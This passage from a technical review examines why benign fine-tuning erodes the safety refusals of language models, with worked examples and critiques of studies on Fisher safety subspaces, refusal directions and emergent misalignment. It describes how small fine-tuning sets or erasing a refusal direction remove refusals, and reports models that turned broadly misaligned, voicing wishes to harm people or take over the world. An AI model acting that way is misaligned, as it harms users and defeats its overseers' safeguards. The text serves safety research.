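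Qi and colleagues suggested that safety might degrade because the models forget their safety training or because learning to be helpful conflicts with learning to be harmless. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily add to it. The training settings therefore matter as well as the data, which is a problem for a forecast based only on the starting gradient, though larger steps may just move the weights further in the same direction.

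### Why a random update should be harmless

The damage is puzzling if only a few directions in weight space matter for refusals. Springer and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix, F, to find these directions. F measures how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's output distribution on safety prompts. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the strength of the effect along its eigenvector. The d directions with the largest eigenvalues span the safety-sensitive subspace.

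Suppose an update of length η points in a random direction in a space of n weights. By symmetry, each of n perpendicular directions receives on average 1/n of the squared length, so the sensitive subspace receives d/n. For a model with 8 billion weights and a subspace of 1,000 dimensions, that is one part in 8 million. The expected safety loss, to leading order, is

η² · (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / 2n

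so a few very sensitive directions cost little when the update spreads over billions of others.

Real updates aren't random, because they follow the gradients of particular texts through the same layers that produce refusals, but they can look random by one measure. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found the main directions of the weight change that alignment training had produced in each of five models, then measured how much of a later fine-tuning update lay along them. The share was about the same as for random directions, whether the new data were math problems or harmful answers. But the part of the update along the main alignment directions affected behaviour more than an equally large part along random ones, so a small overlap doesn't guarantee a small effect.

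### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues define the Alignment Instability Condition as three properties that together let an initially harmless update become harmful. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights θ*, and let P be the projection onto the safety-sensitive subspace.

Low-rank sensitivity means that d directions account for nearly all of F. Their eigenvalues are each at least λ, and the remaining eigenvalues sum to at most a small number ε.

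Initial orthogonality means that the first gradient has almost no component in the subspace (‖Pg‖ ≤ ε). If this component is larger, the weights drift into the subspace in proportion to training time, and a first-step forecast would predict the drift.

Curvature coupling means that the gradient turns toward the subspace as the weights move. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The product Hg gives the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction, and the condition is

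‖F^(1/2) P H g‖ ≥ γ

F^(1/2) converts the turn from a distance in weight space into an effect on the model's safety outputs, so a larger γ means the training path bends faster toward changes that matter for safety.

### The fourth-power law

The derivation treats training as a continuous path on which the weights always move against the current gradient. Time t is then the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights start with velocity −g. Moving at that velocity changes the gradient at the rate −Hg, so the weights accelerate by +Hg, and the path begins as

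θ(t) − θ* = −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + terms in t³ and higher

The term −t·g contributes almost nothing inside the sensitive subspace because of initial orthogonality. The acceleration contributes at least γt²/2 there, measured by its effect on the outputs, because of curvature coupling. Once the acceleration's contribution outweighs the small contribution from −t·g, the drift into the subspace grows with the square of time.

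Springer and colleagues measure safety loss as the KL divergence between the aligned and fine-tuned models on safety prompts, assuming that the aligned model's responses there were ideal. The divergence is zero at θ* and can't be negative, so it has no first-order term. Its second-order term is half the squared drift, when the drift is weighted by F. Substituting γt²/2 gives

safety loss ≈ ½ · (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

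Doubling the training time would then multiply the loss by 16. The paper presents this as an explanation for safety failures that seem sudden. Half of the exponent comes from the choice of measure, because the logits change only as t² and the KL divergence is roughly the square of that change.

The proof has a gap because Springer and colleagues carry an error term into its last line and then drop it. The term comes from the second-order formula for the safety loss, whose error can be as large as the cube of the whole weight change, including the part outside the sensitive subspace. The weight change is at first proportional to t, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than the predicted t⁴ effect when t is small. If both terms had a coefficient of 1, the error at t = 0.1 could be ten times the predicted effect.

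A fourth-power law can still hold if the first gradient has exactly zero first-order effect on the safety outputs, because those outputs then change only as t². But the outputs are nonlinear in the weights, which adds another t² term that can strengthen the drift or cancel it. The sensitive subspace may also rotate during training. In the extension to this case, the law holds only if the curvature coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

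### Two sources of curvature

The argument refers to the curvature of the loss, which isn't the same as nonlinearity in the model. Even when a model's outputs are exactly linear in its weights, a squared-error loss is a curved function of those weights. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, separate the two sources:

H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ ℓ′ₖ ∇²fₖ

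Here J contains the gradients of the outputs, S contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and ℓ′ₖ is the loss derivative for output fₖ. The Gauss–Newton term, JᵀSJ, is present in a linear model and determines how the linearized model trains. The sum contains the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, so it is zero in a linear model. In a nonlinear model, it reflects how the kernel changes during training.

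In the two-weight model f = a·b, the ratio of the nonlinear part to the Gauss–Newton part equals the ratio in Chizat and colleagues' test for lazy training. It is 0.05 for the large starting weights and 5 for the small ones.

A purely linear model can satisfy the Alignment Instability Condition. Let the fine-tuning loss be

L = ½θᵀHθ − bᵀθ, with H = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and b = (1, 0)

and let the safety loss be 50 times the square of the second weight. Training starts with both weights at zero. The gradient is Hθ − b, which is (−1, 0) at the start, so the first step changes only the first weight and a first-step forecast predicts no safety loss at all. But Hg is (−1, −0.5), so the second weight begins to move as −t²/4. At t = 0.2 it has reached about −0.01, for a safety loss of 0.005. At t = 0.4 it has reached about −0.04, for a loss of 0.08, which is 16 times as much.

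These figures use only the leading term. The exact losses are 0.0038 and 0.048, a ratio of about 12, so the loss is already growing more slowly than the fourth power. Between t = 2 and t = 4, the loss grows less than threefold. It levels off at 22.2 when training ends.

Up to a constant, this loss is half the squared error of a linear model on two training examples. One output is θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, with a target of 1, and the other is about 0.87θ₂, with a target of about −0.58. At the start, the two examples pull θ₂ equally hard in opposite directions. As θ₁ rises, the error on the first example shrinks and its pull weakens, so the second example starts to move θ₂. Because the model is linear, its kernel never changes, and a frozen-kernel prediction that tracks the errors as they shrink correctly predicts the whole path, including the final loss of 22.2.

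The same early drift can also come from nonlinearity in the model. One example is a model with a single output, f = θ₁ − 0.5θ₁θ₂, a target of 1 and the same safety loss. Again, the first gradient is (−1, 0) and the second weight initially moves as −t²/4. But the gradient of f with respect to the second weight is zero at the starting weights, so that weight never moves in the linearized model.

| | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
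|---|---|---|
| Safety loss at t = 0.2, leading term | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Safety loss at t = 0.4, leading term | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Safety loss when training ends | 22.2 | 1.9 |
| First-step forecast | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen-kernel prediction for the end | 22.2 | 0 |

The fourth-power law is therefore evidence against first-step forecasts, but not by itself against frozen-kernel predictions. A developer who saw safety loss grow sixteenfold with each doubling of training time couldn't tell from this whether the kernel had changed. To find out, they would have to compute how much each part of the Hessian contributes to γ, which Springer and colleagues don't do.

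The example also helps to judge Springer and colleagues' claim that first-order defences are insufficient. Checking the first gradient fails, as they say. But a developer could hold the second weight at zero throughout training, which would prevent all the safety loss and keep three quarters of the improvement on the fine-tuning task. This works because the sensitive direction is fixed in the example. If it rotates, the developer has to keep finding it, as they acknowledge.

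In real models, the loss in task performance may be larger. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the main alignment directions. Math accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. They concluded that the alignment directions support learning in general rather than safety specifically. However, they found these directions from weight changes, and the Fisher matrix might pick out different ones.

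### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained each model on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, then gave it 520 harmful prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5.

The three benign datasets are SamSum (conversation summaries), GSM8K (school math problems) and Alpaca Random 100 (a random sample). Alpaca Top 100 consists of ordinary-looking examples that earlier researchers chose by gradient matching because they damage safety. Of the other datasets, one contains risky financial advice, one contains bad medical advice, and Pure Bad pairs harmful requests with answers that comply.

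| Fine-tuning data | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| SamSum | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca Random 100 | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| GSM8K Random 100 | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
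| Pure Bad | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness score didn't rise when it was fine-tuned on summarization or math with LoRA. The damage also depended heavily on the model. After full fine-tuning on 100 math problems, Qwen scored 3.42, not far below its score after training on bad medical advice, while Llama scored only 1.38.

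To check for low-rank sensitivity, they estimated F separately for each weight matrix, using gradients on 100 safe responses. The eigenvalues fell off steeply. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some drop was inevitable, but a steep fall among the largest ones is still evidence that a few directions dominate.

They then calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model. If δ is the weight change after a random projection that makes the calculation affordable, the score is

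overlap = δᵀFδ

Because F is the average outer product of each gradient with itself, this equals the average of (gradient · δ)² over the safe responses. Leaving aside the projection and the separate treatment of each matrix, the score is the average squared first-order change in the log-probability of a safe response, so it uses the same first-order information as endpoint linearization. Squaring removes the sign, so an update that made safe responses more likely could score as high as one that made them less likely.

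The score largely worked in full fine-tuning. The bad-advice datasets produced overlap similar to that of Pure Bad, and the benign datasets produced much less. The main exception was Alpaca Top 100, which raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models but which the score didn't clearly separate from the benign datasets. Overlap was also low on the benign data even though the math problems damaged Qwen.

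Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture, or that predicting its effects requires second-order information. They didn't test either explanation.

They present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, using only the fine-tuning data and a Fisher matrix computed in advance. But the formula contains the final weight change, so the developer has to complete the training run first. By then, the developer could test the model on harmful prompts instead. The score's success in full fine-tuning suggests that gradients at the starting weights remain informative about the trained model. This is mildly encouraging for linearization, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the weight change.

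Springer and colleagues didn't measure the fourth-power law. They also didn't measure whether the first gradients were orthogonal to the sensitive subspace or how large γ was, which they say would take too much computation. A direct test of the law would track the KL divergence on safety prompts at closely spaced points early in training. When training time doubles, the divergence should grow about sixteenfold if curvature causes the drift and about fourfold if the first gradient already overlaps with the subspace.

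Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on timing in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In the runs they tracked that ended with weaker refusals, compliance with harmful requests rose by 22 percentage points in total, 9 of them in the first 25 of 200 steps. If compliance had risen with the fourth power of the number of steps throughout, only 1/4,096 of the rise would have come by then. This doesn't refute the fourth-power law, which covers only an unspecified early period and describes KL divergence rather than compliance. But any fourth-power phase was probably over within a few dozen steps.

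### Damage to the route from recognition to refusal

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues propose a different explanation based on the same Fisher matrix. They argue that fine-tuned models still recognize harmful requests but no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They call this step "routing" and place the damage in the network's last layers.

Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000, until they complied with none of the harmful prompts in a benchmark. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples then raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 85.7% in the first version and 59.6% in the second. In a version aligned with DPO, the share rose from 0% to 67%. Other abilities suffered less. In a separate model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning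 reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 77.4%.

Both groups find that a few directions dominate the safety Fisher matrix, but they give different accounts of how the matrix changes during training. In Springer and colleagues' theory, alignment occupies sharply curved directions from the start. Guo and colleagues found that refusal training shrank the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then increased the largest eigenvalue 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's weight matrices, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. In the middle layers, the safety eigenvalues kept shrinking.

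The Fisher matrix can change without the kernel changing. Guo and colleagues computed theirs from the gradients of the log-probability of refusals, which contain the prediction gap. Both the gap and the gradients shrink as a model becomes certain to refuse and grow again when it stops refusing, even if its logits are exactly linear in the weights. This could explain much of the flattening and the later sharpening. It explains the contrast between layers less naturally, since a larger gap on the same tokens would raise the eigenvalues in every layer.

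Guo and colleagues tested whether the last layer was responsible by copying activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words over compliance words. But the model computes its first word directly from those activations, which also reflect the effects of all the earlier layers, so copying them would almost certainly have produced such a result wherever the damage arose.

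Cao and colleagues provide better evidence about where the change occurs. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the aligned models' activations, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned models. At the end of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last position before the reply, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank, and it shrank more in models whose refusals had weakened more. These results support the routing account, but in five of the eight models the change was already visible halfway through the network, so the damage isn't confined to the last layers.

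Refusals also return easily. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the success rate of harmful requests back to 0%. In the version with more refusal training, starting the reply with an apology reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. LoRA delayed the damage in that version but didn't prevent it, with the rate rising from 11% after 100 examples to 31% after 5,000.

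Their test of data selection bears most directly on first-step forecasts. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama on the 100 least similar. Between 53% and 55% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. The starting gradients predicted some of the difference in harm, but choosing data with low similarity didn't keep the model safe. With a second ranking method, the examples ranked safest made one of the three versions more harmful than random examples did.

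This pattern fits Springer and colleagues' warning that the first gradients can be falsely reassuring, though the least similar examples in a dataset needn't have gradients orthogonal to the safety-sensitive subspace. It also fits a linear model in which small first-order effects add up over many steps. Training the linearized model on the same 100 examples and comparing its refusals with the real model's would help distinguish these explanations, but neither group did this.

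## The view that the important effects come from features inside the model

The linear and curvature views both concern how a model's outputs respond when training changes its weights. On a third view, the effects of fine-tuning depend mainly on which features it uses or changes. Features are directions in a model's activations, the values it computes between the prompt and the reply. Language models represent many things this way, such as whether a request is harmful.

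The view has two forms. In one, training switches on features the model already has, so a small weight change can alter its behaviour on many kinds of prompt. This could happen in a model that is perfectly linear in its weights. In the other, training alters features or builds new ones, so the kernel changes and predictions based on the initial kernel fail.

### The refusal direction

The best-known example of an existing feature is the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. If r is that difference scaled to length one, erasing the direction from an activation x means replacing it as follows:

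x → x − (r · x) r

When Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction, the models rarely refused harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They also found the direction in base models, which have had no safety training, and suggested that safety fine-tuning repurposes it.

If that is right, refusal training needs to add little to the model. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images as well as text. Before safety fine-tuning, harmful requests to locate something in an image lay close to harmless requests along the refusal direction. Fine-tuning moved them toward other harmful requests and raised their refusal rate by 76 to 90 percentage points, while over-refusal rose by only 2.3 to 3.5 points.

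Later work has found more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' results on fine-tuned models.

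Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and for missing information. Although the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, adding any of them had about the same effect on how often the model refused harmful and harmless prompts. Erasing the safety direction was more selective, leaving refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. A single direction therefore works well for controlling refusal but doesn't fully describe how models refuse.

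### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When they asked the model unrelated questions, some of its answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect.

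Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the size of the effect depended on the questions. On eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of harmful requests after training on insecure code, compared with 99.0% after secure code. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from the loss of refusals under ordinary fine-tuning, and it is relevant to safety training only as another case in which narrow data changes a disposition.

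Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). One explanation is that pretraining gave the model a feature for something like a malicious character, and that bad examples of any kind strengthen it. As evidence for this, Soligo and colleagues found similar directions associated with misalignment in separately fine-tuned models, and could use a direction from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

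Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also looked for shared components. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, each on a different kind of bad advice. They ranked the attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, by how far each moved the activations toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

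| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads' outputs from the starting model | With random heads' outputs from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but the selected heads clearly mattered. The test is weaker evidence that training switched on an existing feature, because Haseeb and Tahir computed each misalignment direction in the fine-tuned model. The three models ended up similar, but this might also have happened if training had built the same new feature in each one.

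Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a set of questions before harmful fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how aligned its answers to those questions were afterwards. The starting model therefore matters, but a kernel computed at the starting weights would also predict this.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2026 follow-up by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models reach general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the training topic, by measures of efficiency and stability. One possible reason is that strengthening a single existing feature takes a smaller weight change than learning to give bad advice only about medicine.

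### Broad effects without nonlinearity

The kernel shows how an existing feature can spread the effects of training. Take one weight matrix W, which multiplies an incoming activation h. At a single position in the text, the gradient of a logit with respect to W is the product of h and a second vector g, which measures how sensitive the logit is to the matrix's output. For two prompts x and x′, this matrix's contribution to the kernel is

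(g · g′) × (h · h′)

If many prompts use the same refusal feature, their "Sorry" logits depend on the matrix's output in similar ways, so g · g′ is large. Suppose all the vectors have the same length, and the cosine similarities are 0.9 for g and g′ and 0.5 for h and h′. Then a training step on this matrix that raises the "Sorry" logit on one prompt raises it 45% as much on the other. Fine-tuning can therefore have broad side effects even while the model stays linear in its weights, and these effects would be predictable from the gradients at the start of training.

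The experiments on refusal and misalignment directions don't establish this linearity, because they change activations, not weights. Finding similar directions in several trained models doesn't show that training took a straight path to them either. Endpoint linearization of an emergently misaligned model would test the linearity more directly.

### When fine-tuning changes the features

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, ask when fine-tuning reuses features and when it changes them. They study a diagonal linear network, which repeats the two-weight model for every input and adds up the results. Each input has its own first-layer weight w and second-layer weight v, and the network subtracts a second copy of the model so that the output can start at zero. They train the network on one task, reset the second-layer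 weights to a fixed size, and train it on another task until the error is zero.

Many settings of the weights fit the second task perfectly. Anguita and colleagues derive which one training selects, and find four regimes. They call training that learns features "rich", as opposed to "lazy".

| Regime | Solutions that fine-tuning favours | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Many small changes, mostly to features that pretraining made strong | Small starting weights overall, with the first layer larger than the second |
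| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Many small changes spread over all features | Large starting weights overall, or a large reset value for the second layer |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | A few features, whether or not pretraining used them | A first layer much smaller than the second, and a small reset value |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | A few features, preferably ones that pretraining used | An intermediate balance between the layers |

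The idea that training switches on existing features corresponds to the lazy regime that depends on pretraining, and the idea that training changes those features corresponds to the rich regimes. Anguita and colleagues prove that a network can't have both the strongest bias toward pretrained features and the strongest bias toward using only a few features.

The regime also depends on how large a feature's coefficient must be in the new task, compared with pretraining. Anguita and colleagues measure laziness with an exponent that runs from 1 (rich) to 2 (lazy). In the limit that most favours lazy reuse, their formula gives 1.96 when the two coefficients are equal and 1.55 when the new one must be ten times as large. By analogy, safety training might stay close to linear when it slightly strengthens a refusal feature, but not when it must make a weak feature dominate the reply.

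Their experiments on larger networks support part of the theory. They trained an image classifier on 98 categories and fine-tuned it on two others, repeating this for 50 random choices of the two. Making the early layers start with smaller weights relative to the last ones improved the classifier's accuracy on new images after fine-tuning. But developers don't usually reset a language model's output layer before safety training, and nobody has worked out which of the four regimes a modern assistant would fall into.

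There is more direct evidence that kernels change during training, though it comes from image classifiers trained from scratch. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked the empirical NTK over 10,000 training steps. It changed rapidly for about the first 2,000 steps, then kept changing within a narrow range, which they call the cone effect. Earlier researchers had described this later phase as approximately lazy.

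Fine-tuning may not begin with a nearly settled kernel, even if pretraining has taken the language model through the rapid phase. When Zhou and colleagues switched to linearized training partway through, the final accuracy was generally better the later they switched, even after step 2,000, so the confined movement of the kernel still mattered. They also found a case in which the kernel never settled. Safety fine-tuning also introduces new data and a new objective, which their experiments did not.

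Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, provide evidence from refusal training itself. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three ordinary tasks in turn and mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. In one condition, the models trained on written refusals to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. In another, the models trained only to match the starting model's logits on the same examples.

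On Mistral, training on the written responses reduced compliance with harmful requests by an average of 51.1 percentage points from the starting model and raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Matching the logits changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. Training on the written responses also rotated the refusal direction further, even though it made the model refuse more. On Llama, refusals largely persisted when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado erased the direction they had extracted from the trained model.

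These results are hard to explain if refusal training only strengthens one fixed direction. They don't prove that the kernel changed much, because the refusal direction is only a small part of the activations that enter the kernel. Training could also have strengthened other refusal features already present in the starting model.

### A sudden turn in a rank-1 adapter

Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which adds the product of one column of weights and one row to a weight matrix. They reported that the adapter's direction turned abruptly during training, at about the point where the model became misaligned. This looks like evidence that the model suddenly acquired a new feature.

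To measure the turn, they subtracted the adapter's weights at one step from its weights five steps earlier and from its weights five steps later, then took the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have reversed course.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They found a spike in this measure at about step 200, but it didn't match the rise in misaligned answers, and it didn't return when they trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again. However, the spike comes from a run with a rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores they compare it with come from a run with rank-32 adapters, so the mismatch is weaker evidence against Turner and colleagues than it first appears.

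The softmax alone could produce a jump in behaviour, as it can for refusals. If training raises the logit of a misaligned opening relative to an aligned one by 0.2 per step, the probability of the misaligned opening rises from 10% to 90% in only 22 steps.

The scoring can make the jump even sharper. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If the alignment score of a model's typical answer fell steadily from 35 to 25, the measured misalignment rate could go from near zero to near 100%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a finding that misalignment rates shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

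A smoother measure would help separate these causes. Haseeb and Tahir compared the average log-probability per token of a misaligned answer with that of an aligned one. On the validation prompts, fine-tuning raised this difference by about 0.29 in each of their three models. They didn't track it during training, but if it rose steadily while the rate of misaligned answers jumped, the jump would probably come from the softmax or the scoring.

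Neither the softmax nor the judge can directly explain a turn in the weights. The form of the adapter might, even if the model is exactly linear in its full weight matrix. Suppose training pushes that matrix in a constant direction, with strength 3 on one feature and 1 on another. The column b starts at zero and the row a starts at (0.1, 1). Because each factor's gradient depends on the other, continuous training gives

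b(t) = (0.1 · sinh 3t, sinh t)

The first entry starts smaller but soon overtakes the second, because the hyperbolic sine, sinh, grows almost exponentially. The angle between b and the second feature's axis grows from 17 degrees at the start to 40 at t = 1 and 80 at t = 2. A linearization around the adapter's starting weights does not predict this rotation, because it keeps a at its starting value and moves b along a straight line. Full fine-tuning of the same matrix would also follow a straight line.

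A turn in a rank-1 adapter is therefore weak evidence that training changed the model's own features. But the turn in this example is gradual, so it doesn't explain a sharp bend within ten steps. Repeating the measurement with full fine-tuning would show whether the bend depends on the adapter.

### Misalignment after the task is learned

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, with secure code as a control. They then had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as power, deception and violence, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, scored significantly worse with insecure code than with the control in both training runs. Three others did so in one run.

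When emergent misalignment occurred, it usually appeared late in training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint at which their misalignment showed no statistically significant difference from the control's. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping at that checkpoint preserved at least 90% of the task learning.

OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

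A frozen-kernel prediction can account for this result, but a scaled-up first-step forecast can't, because it would reduce both effects to 3% of their original size. If the number of steps stays the same, cutting the learning rate to 3% is roughly equivalent to stopping after 3% of the training time. Suppose the task and the misalignment are separate components of a linear model, and the task's eigenvalue is 14 times as large. After 3% of the training time, the model would have learned 97.7% of the task and 23.5% of the misalignment, as in the experiment. This match is no evidence that GPT-4o was linear, because two eigenvalues were chosen to fit two numbers, but it means the result doesn't refute linearity.

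The late onset is also less decisive than it seems. When this linear model has learned 93% of the task, it already has 17% of its final misalignment, which for DeepSeek-V3.1 would be about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale. In one of the Llama models, a difference of 0.99 points narrowly missed statistical significance, so a gradual rise could have gone undetected. But in one DeepSeek run, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply. Two independent linear components wouldn't produce such a delay, though interacting ones could, as in the linear example of a delayed safety loss.

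The curvature view, in which the training path bends toward misaligned answers to general questions, explains the delay more naturally. Schreiber and Goldstein didn't measure gradients or curvature, so their results can't show whether this happened.

If training switches on existing features, its effect should depend on how closely the data relate to those features. Reckless medical advice is closer to questions about harm than flawed code is, and fine-tuning on it made all 12 models misaligned. The misalignment appeared after 39% of the task on average, and stopping training early could never prevent it while keeping 90% of the task performance. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell in several narrow domains.

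The late onset with insecure code is harder to reconcile with Soligo and colleagues' finding that general misalignment is easier to reach than narrow misalignment. If that were true of code, general misalignment should come first.

A late onset makes more sense if training builds new features. Betley and colleagues compared emergent misalignment to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers could test this by computing the kernel between the code examples and the general questions at the start of training and again just before the misalignment appears. If new features caused the misalignment, the kernel should have changed substantially by then.

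The effect of model size is weak evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment requires a departure from the linearized regime. Sun and Raskutti's theory implies that wider networks should stay closer to their linearization, so if such a departure were required, one might expect less emergent misalignment in larger models. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, larger models became more misaligned after training on insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67. After medical training the correlation was 0.90. But larger models also have more features for training to switch on, and the trend for code depends heavily on a few models with more than 200 billion weights.

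## Which training methods stay near the linear approximation

Whether fine-tuning stays in the linearized regime seems to depend heavily on the training method. Nguyen and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using six public reasoning models trained with either reinforcement learning or SFT.

For each model, the measure was the KL divergence between the trained model's probabilities and those computed from an endpoint linearization of the logits.

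| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Data | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | Mixed | 12.73 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | Math and code | 17.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | Math | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | Code | 0.125 |
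| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | Math | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | DAPO | Math | 0.052 |

GRPO samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DAPO is a variant of it.

The linearized models closely matched the models trained with reinforcement learning, but the approximation failed for the SFT models. Qwen models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so a uniform prediction over them would have a divergence of at most ln(150,000), or about 11.9. Both linearized SFT models did worse than this uniform prediction on average.

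Two of the trained models started from Qwen3-8B-Base. The divergence was 0.042 after GRPO on math and 17.95 after SFT on math and code, so the starting model can't explain the difference.

Nguyen and colleagues also computed the empirical NTK between 256 examples in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using gradients from the feed-forward layers. Reinforcement learning left most kernel entries almost unchanged, while SFT changed many of them substantially. In the public models, reinforcement learning rotated the main directions of the activations much less than SFT. These results support both parts of kernel behaviour, linear change and fixed gradients, for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

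### What a low divergence leaves open

Nguyen and colleagues don't report how far training moved each model's probabilities, which makes a low divergence hard to interpret. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and training raises the probability of one from 50% to 65%. A forecast of no change would have a divergence of 0.046, about as low as the linearized models' divergences in the table.

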